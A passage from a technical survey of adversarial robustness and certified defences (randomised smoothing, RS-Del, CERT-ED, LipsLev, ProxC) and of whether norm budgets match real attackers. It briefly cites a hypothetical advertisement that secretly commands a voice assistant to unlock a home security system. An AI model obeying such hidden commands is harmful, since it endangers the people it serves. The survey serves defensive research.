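If every TCP connection in the data has a flag and no other connection does, the algorithm deletes the first two rules. The remaining two require every TCP connection to have a flag, which is too strict. A single example of a TCP connection without a flag removes the third rule and leaves the correct rule, which allows only TCP connections to have a flag.

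Sheatsley and colleagues then use a logic solver to change the features of an invalid adversarial example until it satisfies the learned rules or exceeds its budget. They call this projection, although unlike PGD's projection, it doesn't search for the nearest point.

If a real rule is missing, the model looks weaker than it is because the test counts impossible inputs as successful attacks. Learned rules can also forbid a valid combination that happens to be absent from the data, which makes the model look stronger than it is because an attacker could still use that combination. Sheatsley and colleagues guard against this second error by choosing the most permissive rules their method can learn.

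## What can be proved within a limit

The robust accuracies reported so far all come from attacks. A failed attack doesn't prove that there are no errors within the limit, because a better search might still find one. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that researchers broke six of the nine defences accepted for a 2018 machine-learning conference months before the conference took place, and thirteen more defences soon afterwards.

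A *certified radius* is a budget within which the model's output provably can't change. The proof covers every attack inside the limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. *Certified accuracy* at a given budget is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. True robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

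Most proof methods are conservative and sometimes fail to certify an input that is in fact safe, so a small certified radius doesn't mean that an error is close by. Exact methods determine whether an input is safe, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (internal values).

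### Gaussian noise and the L2 norm

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the network at all. They build a new classifier around it, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy and outputs the most common label. This is called randomised smoothing. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, the certified L2 radius is

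$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16.

The proof asks how far $p$ can fall when an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Of all the networks that give the top label with probability $p$ before the move, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image. For that network, the probability after the move is

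$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, the worst network's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.91 when the attacker moves the image by 0.5, to 0.63 at a distance of 1, and to 0.50 at 1.16. Every other network with the same $p$ does at least as well. The formula gives the strongest guarantee possible from $p$ alone, because $p$ doesn't rule out the worst network.

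This simple form treats all the other labels as one. A more general version uses the probability of the runner-up and gives a larger radius when the remaining probability is split among several labels.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The sampling also caps the radius at about $3.8\sigma$, because the lower bound on $p$ is 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

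More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. These were the results on ImageNet, in per cent, with the best noise level for each radius:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

Huang and colleagues reported that the best certified accuracy at a radius of about 0.5 had reached 71% by 2023. But the usual L2 budget for attacks on ImageNet is 3.0, and at that radius the 2019 classifier could guarantee only 12% of its answers.

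An L2 certificate also gives little protection under L∞. If an attacker changes each of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet photograph by 0.0013, the L2 norm of the change is already 0.5. That is a third of one step per number in an 8-bit file, while the usual L∞ budget is four steps.

### Interval bounds and the L∞ norm

An L∞ limit gives every input number its own range, which suits a method called interval bound propagation. The method starts with the lowest and highest value of each input, calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer could take, and repeats this layer by layer up to the output. The box constraint is easy to include because it only narrows the starting ranges.

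A unit that adds up weighted inputs reaches its lowest value when every input with a positive weight is at the low end of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the high end. It reaches its highest value when these are reversed. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the resulting range with zero. If the correct label's score stays above every other score across the computed ranges, this proves without sampling that no change within the limit can alter the predicted label.

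The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two inputs are both 0.5, the budget is 0.1, and the network works as follows:

| Quantity | Calculated range | True range |
|---|---|---|
| First input, $x_1$ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Second input, $x_2$ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| $h_2 = x_1$ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Output, $h_1 - h_2$ | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

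The output equals $x_2$, but the method pairs the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, which would require $x_1$ to be both 0.4 and 0.6. If the label changes when the output drops below 0.3, the input is safe, but the method fails to certify it. Such errors build up over many layers, so networks usually need special training before interval bounds prove much about them.

Strings cause a more basic problem because the method requires a fixed list of inputs. An insertion or deletion changes the length of the list and shifts every later letter, so there is no fixed range for each position.

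Even when only substitutions are allowed, the ranges are nearly useless. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that an attacker with one substitution may use it at any position, so the range at every position has to cover the whole alphabet. Together, those ranges allow every text of that length, including texts that deserve another label. Earlier researchers avoided this by allowing only a few synonyms for each word, or by running the model's first layers separately on every possible edited text.

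### Random deletion for strings

RS-Del adapts randomised smoothing to strings by deleting tokens instead of adding noise. A token is whatever unit the edits apply to, such as a byte or a word. RS-Del deletes each token independently with a fixed probability $q$, the deletion rate, and runs the original classifier on what is left. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

Suppose an attacker substitutes $r$ tokens. Now apply the same random deletions to the original and the altered string. With probability $q^r$, the deletions remove all $r$ of the substituted positions, and what remains of the two strings is identical. The classifier can give different answers only in the other cases, so the probability of the top label falls by at most $1 - q^r$. If it was $p$ before the attack, the label keeps its majority as long as

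$$p - (1 - q^r) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With a deletion rate of 0.9 and a probability of 0.99, six substitutions leave at least 0.99 − 1 + 0.531, or 0.521. Seven leave only 0.468, so the certified radius is 6. The theorem in *RS-Del* gives the radius as

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - p)}{\log q} \right\rfloor$$

when all labels have the same decision threshold. In the example this is 6.39 rounded down, which agrees.

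The deletion rate limits how many substitutions can be certified for any classifier. Even if $p$ were exactly 1, a rate of 0.9 would certify only six, because $0.9^7$ is below a half. A rate of 0.95 allows 13 and a rate of 0.995 allows 138. A high rate, however, leaves the classifier with very little text.

### Adding and removing tokens

Adding and removing tokens give different bounds. Suppose random deletion drops each token independently with probability $q$. If an attacker adds $r$ tokens, all of them are deleted with probability $q^r$, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as a randomly shortened copy of the original. The top label's probability on the changed text is therefore at least $p\,q^r$, where $p$ is its probability on the original.

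If the attacker removes $r$ tokens, the argument runs the other way. With probability $q^r$, random deletion would have removed the same tokens from the original anyway. The classifier is wrong on only $1 - p$ of the shortened originals, so it can be wrong on at most $(1-p)/q^r$ of the shortened altered strings. With the same rate and probability as before, the results are:

| Attacker's edits | Lowest possible probability of the top label | Edits it survives |
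|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | $p - 1 + q^r$ | 6 |
| Additions | $p\,q^r$ | 6 |
| Removals | $1 - (1-p)/q^r$ | 37 |

An attacker who may mix all three types gets the substitution bound, so the certified Levenshtein radius is 6.

These figures assume that the classifier certifies the original string. A deployed system receives only a string that an attacker may already have altered, so the useful question is whether the original would have had the same label. If the attacker added 37 tokens, the original is 37 removals away from the received string. The larger radius therefore applies to the attacker's additions and the smaller one to the attacker's removals. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) lists its radii this way.

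### Malware and news items

The RS-Del study tested the method on Windows malware detection, treating each program as a string of bytes. With a deletion rate of 99.5%, the detector was 96.5% accurate on unaltered files, compared with 98.9% without smoothing, and the median certified radius was 137 bytes. That is one byte below the maximum possible at that rate, so for most files the deletion rate limited the radius far more than the detector's errors did. Raising the rate to 99.9% increased the median radius to 688 bytes but cut accuracy to 83.7%.

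At a radius of 128 bytes, certified accuracy was 91%. Smoothing needed roughly a thousand runs of the detector per file, whereas checking every possible edit would take more than $10^{308}$. But even 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the test, and malware authors can change far more than that. Four of the six published attacks in the study went well beyond the certified distance. Smoothing often still helped beyond that distance, but without a guarantee.

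CERT-ED extends the method to classifiers with more than two labels by using the probability of the runner-up label. Suppose the top label has a probability of 0.58, the runner-up has 0.10, and the deletion rate is 0.9. The earlier formula certifies no substitutions. CERT-ED certifies two, because after two substitutions the top label still has a probability of at least 0.39 and the runner-up has at most 0.29.

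On AG-News, a collection of short news items in four topics, CERT-ED was 93.33% accurate with a deletion rate of 80%, only 1.5 percentage points below the same language model without smoothing. The median certified radius was two words on AG-News, where items average 38 words, and eight words on SatNews, where articles average 385.

Many earlier certificates for text cover only substitutions, as does the more recent *CluCERT* (2025), which counts changed tokens. These certificates do not apply if even one word is inserted.

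CERT-ED defines edits on words separated by spaces, whatever tokeniser the language model uses. It deletes whole words before the model splits the rest into tokens, so the proof doesn't depend on how a misspelling changes the tokens. The certificates are probabilistic. Each was computed from 5,000 runs of the model at 95% confidence, so it has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

### Deletion rates that depend on length

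A fixed deletion rate suits some texts better than others. At a rate of 90%, a 400-word article keeps about 40 words, which may be more than the classifier needs, while a 20-word message keeps about two. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore raise the rate for longer texts. For a text of $n$ words, the setting they tested is

$$q(n) = \max\!\left(q_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

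where $k$ is the number of words that a long text keeps on average. If $k$ is 20 and the minimum rate is 0.9, a 400-word text has a rate of 0.95. The ceiling on certified substitutions rises from 6 to 13. Texts of 200 words or fewer stay at 0.9, because a lower rate could leave them with a certified radius of zero.

Adding a word complicates the proof because it makes the text longer, which changes the deletion rate for all the other words. The original and altered texts then differ on average, even when deletion removes every edited word. Huang and colleagues derive a bound on this extra difference. For each possible radius, their program checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and stops at the first one that could change the label.

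The AdaptDel paper tests its method on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, IMDB film reviews, spam, and unreliable news. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the deletion rate for each range of text lengths. The two versions raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average over earlier methods and lost at most two percentage points of accuracy on unaltered texts. The gains were largest for long texts.

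*AdaptDel* also reports that the median number of texts inside the certified limit grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED results, each extra word of radius multiplied the number of texts by roughly 2 to 18 million, so this growth corresponds to a radius only four or five words larger.

### A bound on what one edit can do

Smoothing takes thousands of runs per text and leaves a small chance of error. LipsLev, the method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed, needs one run and leaves no such chance, at least in exact arithmetic. It calculates the most that a single character edit can change the gap between the scores of two labels. If that maximum is $G$ and the current gap is $g$, the certified radius is

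$$\left\lfloor \frac{g}{G} \right\rfloor$$

With a gap of 2.7 and a maximum change of 1 per edit, the label survives two edits. Mathematicians call $G$ a Lipschitz constant.

To find $G$, LipsLev multiplies together a bound for each layer, using ERP distance to track changes between layers:

1. The first layer turns each character into a vector. One edit changes the sequence by at most the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater.
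2. A convolutional layer slides a window along the sequence, so each character affects several outputs. Its bound is the sum of the sizes of the weights at every position in the window.
3. The final layer turns the result into scores. Its bound depends on how much the weights for the two labels differ.

The product is calculated as if one edit caused the worst case in every layer. This rarely happens, so $G$ is usually too large, especially after ordinary training. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, ordinary training gave 86–89% accuracy, but $G$ was between 129 and 2,850 and LipsLev could verify nothing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its own bound during training, which keeps $G$ at 1 or less. Accuracy on unaltered sentences then fell to 63–67%, and verified accuracy rose to only 7–11%.

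LipsLev did better on AG-News. These are the results for the version with the highest ordinary accuracy, 74.80%:

| Method | One edit | Two edits | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, an attack | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7.3 |
| Checking every edited text | 62.07% | Too slow | 29.1 |
| Interval bounds | 29.10% | Not possible | 31.5 |
| LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.01 |

A text can have as many as 85,686 neighbours at one edit, and checking all of them gives the exact robustness figure, 62.07%. The attack's estimate was within 0.13 points of this. LipsLev's proof gave a much worse estimate because it failed to verify more than a third of the texts that were safe. At two edits, the exact figure is unknown but lies between 13.93% and 46.47%.

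Longer texts were easier to verify. In a test on only 50 long news articles, real and fake, one version of LipsLev verified 75.33% at two edits, close to the 79.33% that survived the attack.

LipsLev counts character edits and CERT-ED counts word edits, so they can be compared only roughly. Changing one character usually changes one word, but adding or removing a space splits a word or joins two, which takes two word edits. A radius of two words therefore covers any single-character edit, and at least half of the AG-News items had that radius under CERT-ED. CERT-ED was also 18 points more accurate than LipsLev on unaltered items, but LipsLev is faster and its guarantees are certain.

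The classifiers in these tests had only one convolutional layer. Modern language models are transformers, and no finite $G$ exists for standard transformers. These models also use tokenisers, and LipsLev has no bound for tokenisation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list both as open problems.

### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, try to keep the benefits of smoothing without its thousands of runs. Their method, ProxC, runs the full smoothing certificate in advance on a few hundred sample inputs. It then searches for a confidence threshold that a single noisy copy of an input seldom passes if the full method could not certify that input. The system then approves any new input whose single noisy copy passes the threshold.

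An ordinary certificate applies to one input, whereas ProxC guarantees only that, on average over future inputs, the system approves at most 5% whose label an attacker has changed.

On ImageNet, with an L2 budget of 0.14, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Certified accuracy | Runs per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (ResNet-50) | 56.1% | 2,000 | Each image, with high confidence |
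| ProxC (ResNet-50) | 48.5% | 51 | On average |
| LipNeXt-2B, a 2026 network with a bounded Lipschitz constant | 41.2% | 1 | Each image |

ProxC uses 50 of its 51 runs to choose the label and one to determine whether to approve it. The method performs worse as the L2 budget grows. At a budget of 0.5, it certified 28.0% of images correctly, compared with 47.6% for full smoothing.

For text, Zargarbashi and colleagues applied the method to a CERT-ED classifier on AG-News. The full certificate covered 84.7% of items at one token edit and 60.3% at three. ProxC, whose guarantee applied only to insertions, covered 66.3% and 23.5%.

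An average can also be well below the rate for some classes. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.12, the full method would have refused about 6% of all the images that ProxC approved, but about 12% of the approved cats and deer. The guarantee assumes that the unaltered inputs resemble the sample inputs, so the 5% limit would no longer apply if an attacker could choose which pictures to submit and sent only cats and deer.

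### Proofs and computer arithmetic

The proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different scores from the same network.

Rounding errors can invalidate a proof that succeeds by a tiny margin. If interval bounds show that the correct label leads by at least 0.0000001, rounding errors in the calculation could be larger than the lead. A program can guard against this by rounding the low end of every range down and the high end up, and by allowing for rounding in the network itself. LipsLev has the same weakness when the score gap is almost exactly a whole multiple of $G$.

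Gaussian smoothing is less vulnerable to rounding errors because its theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that makes them. But the theorem assumes true Gaussian noise, which can take any real value, and a computer can produce only a finite set of values.

As an exaggerated example, suppose a program rounds its noise to two decimal places. Noisy copies of a pixel at 0.500 then always have a 0 in the third decimal place, and noisy copies of a pixel at 0.505 always have a 5. A base classifier that used only that digit could give every copy of the first pixel one label and every copy of the second another. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 copies, the program would certify a radius of 1.9, although changing the pixel by 0.005 would switch the label.

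Real noise has much finer steps, and an ordinary network is unlikely to depend on the last digit, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every possible network. One remedy is to use noise that takes only whole steps and redo the proof with their exact probabilities. Random deletion largely avoids the problem, because it needs only a yes-or-no choice for each token.

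## Whether a small distance is the right limit

A proof within a limit is only as useful as the limit itself. The case for limiting attacks to a small distance rests on three premises:

1. A change within the budget leaves the correct answer unchanged. Otherwise, the test can count a right answer as an error.
2. A change that leaves the correct answer unchanged falls within the budget. Otherwise, a model can pass the test and still fail on inputs that people find easy.
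3. The budget describes what real attackers can do. Otherwise, the test reveals little about security.

### Small changes that alter the correct answer

Changing "now" to "not" takes one substitution and reverses the meaning of "the drug is now approved". Adding a zero to a payment of $500 takes one insertion and makes it $5000. Any budget of one or more edits allows either change. If a classifier correctly labels "the drug is now approved" with a certified radius of one edit, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same, wrong label to "the drug is not approved".

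HotFlip's ban on creating vocabulary words would exclude "not", but that protection comes from the extra rule and not from the edit budget.

For images, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested the premise on people recruited online. They altered pictures in two ways within about the same distance. One version was meant to fool only the model, and the other was meant to fool people as well. For L0, a member of the team edited handwritten digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. For L2 and L∞, they used gradient attacks steered by SSIM, a score of how similar two images look. The participants' average accuracies, in per cent, were:

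| Limit | Unaltered | Meant to fool the model | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST digits | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| L2 of 6, CIFAR-10 photographs | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| L∞ of 0.1, CIFAR-10 photographs | 91 | 79 | 36 |

The abstract mentions 299 participants, but the groups described in the full paper add up to 399.

The budgets for photographs were large. An L2 budget of 6 is twelve times the usual one, and an L∞ budget of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that attacks with smaller budgets might be unable to fool people, but suggested that they might also be unable to fool models. Attacks at 8/255 contradict the second suggestion by reducing an undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to zero.

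*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined the customary budget of 8/255. The paper's best model, which later led the RobustBench list, misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled those altered images and got about 64% right on average, while GPT-4 got 44% right. If people also recognised every image the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

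The attack caused only some of the human errors. The same three people scored about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions but still got more than a tenth of those wrong. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and some are hard to recognise even unaltered.

Bartoldson and colleagues therefore tested separately whether an altered image still fitted its label. They accepted an image if at least two of the four raters (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, typically because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

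Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. These figures are rough because there were only three human raters, all from the team that built the model. They are still the best evidence that the premise fails at the standard budget. They also suggest that a perfect score on the benchmark would be a bad sign, because a model could reach it only by giving the original label to images that the label no longer fits.

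This problem probably grows as defences improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a study by Gaziv and others that found attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Faint noise is often enough to change an ordinary network's answer, but an attack on a robust network may have to change what the picture shows.

### Models that ignore real differences

Training a model to be robust to small changes can make it ignore changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that alter the correct answer but not the model's output. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a robust model still labels it 3.

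Their automated attack started from an MNIST digit and searched the other classes for the closest match, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed the original towards that match as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

| Limit | Automated attack | Edited by hand |
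|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The automated L0 attack succeeded on 55% of digits, with about 26 changed pixels on average.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several models on the relabelled digits. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network matched people's labels on 33% of the digits, while a network trained with PGD at that budget matched none. The test used few digits, but every defended model did worse than the undefended one. In a further test, models trained with larger budgets matched people's labels less often.

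One of the models was proven to keep 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. On the 50 digits edited by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but the 87% is based on the original labels, and people labeled most of the edited digits differently.

A model can ignore such changes and still do well on ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the tidiness of MNIST, whose digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a fairly good clue that the digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 per pixel barely affect the count. A model can therefore rely on this clue without losing test accuracy, although the count has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data made robust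 models agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

### Large changes that leave the answer the same

Suppose an image shows a vertical white stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. A person would hardly notice if the stroke moved one pixel to the right, but the move turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. The L0 distance is 40, the L2 distance is 6.3 and the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible.

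In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) found a 7 and a 9 in MNIST with an L2 distance of only 3.21, so any L2 budget that allows the shifted stroke also allows an attacker to replace that 7 with that 9. Goodfellow preferred L∞, under which the two digits are 0.996 apart. An L∞ budget of 0.3 is far too small to turn one into the other, but it also excludes the shifted stroke.

Photographs can change even more and keep the same label. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, show a picture of a rose hip after added noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation. Each version is at an L∞ distance of 240/255 from the original, sixty times the usual ImageNet budget, but still clearly shows a rose hip.

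For text, changing "he died" to "he passed away" takes nine edits and keeps the meaning. Morris and colleagues alter a line by Shakespeare in two ways. Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" takes four edits and alters the meaning. Changing "compare" to "conpp$haaare", "summer's" to "5umm3r's" and "I" to "i" takes nine edits, but most readers could still work out the line. AdaptDel describes edit distance as a syntactic stand-in for meaning.

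Changing the budget can't solve both problems at once. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with an original input $x$ whose closest input with a different correct label is at distance $\varepsilon^*$. Suppose another input is further than $\varepsilon^*$ from $x$ but has the same correct label as $x$. If the budget is below $\varepsilon^*$, the model may fail on that input without the test detecting it. If the budget is $\varepsilon^*$ or more, a model that passes the test must give the wrong answer on the closest input with a different label.

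They also prove that no easy choice of distance avoids this. If a distance always placed inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels, anyone could use it to classify a new input perfectly by keeping one labelled example of each class and finding the nearest. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the original task. Either premise alone is easy to satisfy, since a budget of zero allows no change to the correct answer and an unlimited budget includes every harmless change.

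### What real attackers can do

Many attackers have no reason to keep a change small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five limits that an attacker might face:

| Limit | Does the attack start from a given input? | What the submitted input must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Yes | A person can't tell it from the original |
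| Content-preserving change | Yes | It keeps the content, such as the same person's face |
| Non-suspicious input | No | It looks real to a person |
| Content-constrained input | No | It has the required content, such as working malware |
| Unconstrained input | No | Nothing |

A norm budget at best approximates the requirement that a change be indistinguishable. That requirement makes sense only if someone could compare the altered input with the original and would act on a visible difference.

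Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match. An automated system looks for copies of the broadcast, and the streamer tries to evade it by cropping the picture, adding a large background or filming a television screen. Viewers can see these changes but don't mind them as long as they can follow the fight. The changes are far larger than the usual norm budgets allow.

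In another example, an advertisement secretly instructs a voice assistant to unlock a home's security system. The sound has to seem innocent, but the listener has no original recording to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues concede that even this attack needs special circumstances. Someone who might become suspicious has to be in the room, and the assistant must not confirm the command aloud.

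They argue that most papers on defences against small perturbations describe no plausible attacker, and they ask researchers who cite security as their reason to describe at least one. The study of printed ballots comes closer to doing this than most image tests, because voters or officials might notice specks on a ballot.

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that robustness to one simple type of change is probably not enough for deployed models, because they may face attacks that are hard to define mathematically, such as fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects.

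Human perception doesn't matter for network traffic because nobody looks at the altered record. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that L0 suits security data because the other norms are mostly proxies for human perception. Carlini and colleagues also suggest L0 for binary features.

The L0 norm counts changed features, so it avoids comparing seconds with bytes. But it treats a feature that the attacker fully controls the same as one that is almost impossible to alter, so the argument for L0 is weaker than the argument against the other norms. L0 also allows impossible combinations of values, so Sheatsley and colleagues add rules learned from the data.

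### The defence of norm limits

Carlini and colleagues accept much of this criticism, calling norm limits "highly limited" and agreeing that they don't match real threats perfectly. They defend the limits as well defined, and argue that a model that fails against norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. On this view, passing a norm test is necessary but not sufficient for security.

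The argument is convincing for small budgets on images, where an attacker who can make larger changes can usually make smaller ones too. It is weaker where an edit may change the correct answer. A model that switches its answer from 3 to 5 when the digit becomes a 5 fails the norm test, even though its new answer is correct. The argument also doesn't apply to network records that a system would discard as invalid.

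Besides security, Carlini and colleagues mention measuring a system's worst-case behaviour and comparing machines with people as reasons for such tests. Norm limits can serve those purposes even when the test doesn't model a realistic attacker, although a comparison with people needs images that people can still label.

Researchers who accept a norm limit still have to choose a norm, and they often do so without a good reason. Duhme and colleagues noted in 2026 that researchers typically choose the $p$ in an $\ell_p$ norm without systematically studying how it affects the perturbations.

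### Text limits set by human judgement

Morris and colleagues replaced a distance limit on text with tests of meaning and grammar. They first asked people how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that altered passages kept the meaning of the originals. Both TextFooler and the earlier genetic algorithm are meant to replace words with synonyms, but their changes averaged only 3.28 and 2.70, respectively. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

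They set 4, "agree", as the minimum average score, and used further human studies to find automatic thresholds that would meet it. Both thresholds use cosine similarity between vectors that represent meaning. The minimum became 0.9 for a replaced word and 0.98 for the whole sentence. A grammar checker also rejected changes that introduced errors. These are TextFooler's success rates against BERT, in per cent:

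| Data | Original rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Short film-review sentences | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1 | 14.8 |

Most of the drop came from the word threshold. Without it, success rose again to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check added only about one or two points. The stricter rules also made the changes harder to spot. People asked to tell real sentences from altered ones were right 69.2% of the time under the original rules and 58.8% under the stricter ones. Guessing would give 50%.

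Many of the earlier successes therefore probably depended on changes in meaning. But the low success rates don't prove that BERT is robust to changes that preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues chose the thresholds to exclude bad substitutions, and a sentence threshold of 0.98 may also exclude many good paraphrases. The search also only swapped one word for another, which ruled out paraphrases such as "passed away" for "died".

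Meaning is also not always the right thing to preserve. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

Tests of meaning also require another trained model, whose errors affect the result, whereas an edit distance can be computed from the two strings alone. On a standard benchmark of sentence similarity, the encoder that TextFooler uses has a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

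### Distances based on perception

For images, the obvious replacement is a distance that matches how similar two pictures look to people. SSIM is an early attempt, but Sharif and colleagues found that it can give high scores to different images and low scores to similar ones. Two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89 out of 1, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it scored only 0.77. A small geometric change to an image lowered the score to 0.36, although the image still looked much the same.

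Newer measures compare the internal values that a neural network computes for each image. DreamSim, which Muthukumar and colleagues describe as the best of these, was also trained on many human similarity judgements. In their tests, it could separate most common kinds of image damage from changes that replace the subject.

Unlike an Lp norm, a distance computed by a neural network can itself be attacked. According to Muthukumar and colleagues, all such distances are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so an attacker could look for a change that the distance measure wrongly scores as small. The set of allowed changes also has no convenient shape, so an attack such as PGD can only approximate the projection onto it, which is usually slow.

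Another option is to keep the norm limit and also permit other changes, such as small rotations. This allows more harmless changes, but it still allows images whose correct label has changed. Sharif and colleagues also consider a separate distance limit for each image, which would need either a reliable automatic way to set it or a person's judgement every time.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose that people find the invalid images and remove them from the benchmark. This deals directly with changed labels, but it takes a lot of work. Attacks on different models produce different images, so a check for one model may miss invalid images produced by an attack on another.

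### A distance that depends on direction

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure called *projected displacement*, which treats a change as dangerous if it moves the image towards a known example of another class. For an original $x$, they take up to 50 training images from each other class. Each training image $z$ gives a direction

$$u = \frac{z - x}{\|z - x\|_2}$$

and the measure is

$$d(x, \delta) = \max_u \frac{\max(\delta \cdot u,\, 0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\|z - x\|_2}$$

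where $\delta \cdot u$ is how far the perturbation moves in the direction $u$. A value of 1 means that the change goes halfway to one of the training images.

Suppose an image has two pixels, $x = (0.2, 0.2)$, and the only training image from another class is $(0.8, 0.2)$. The dangerous direction is $(1, 0)$, and half the distance between the two images is 0.3. A change of $(0.3, 0)$ has a value of 1. A change of $(0.15, 0.5)$ has a value of 0.5, although its L2 norm is larger (0.52 compared with 0.3).

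This allowed set is convex, unlike those of neural perceptual distances, so a program can compute the exact projection onto it. A faster option is to rescale the perturbation until it is back within the budget. These methods make it possible to adapt existing attacks, as Muthukumar and colleagues did with AutoAttack.

They tested the measure on ImageNet with 30 kinds of image damage at five levels of severity. A suitable limit on the measure allowed most of the damaged images but excluded changes that turned one photograph into another of a different class. No L∞ limit could do this, because many kinds of damage produced L∞ distances as large as those between unrelated photographs.

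That test was fairly easy, however, because replacing a whole photograph is a much larger change than the edits that turned a 3 into a 5. The measure also detects danger only in the directions of the training images it uses. It gives a value of zero to any change at right angles to all of them, however large, so it could miss a new picture of another class that lay in such a direction.

The main drawback of projected displacement is that it needs labelled training data from the task. An Lp norm works on any list of numbers, whereas projected displacement on ImageNet compares each change with up to 50,000 directions. The need for labels is consistent with the proof by Tramèr and colleagues, because a distance can follow the correct labels more closely only if it contains some information about them.

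### Language models and attacks with no original

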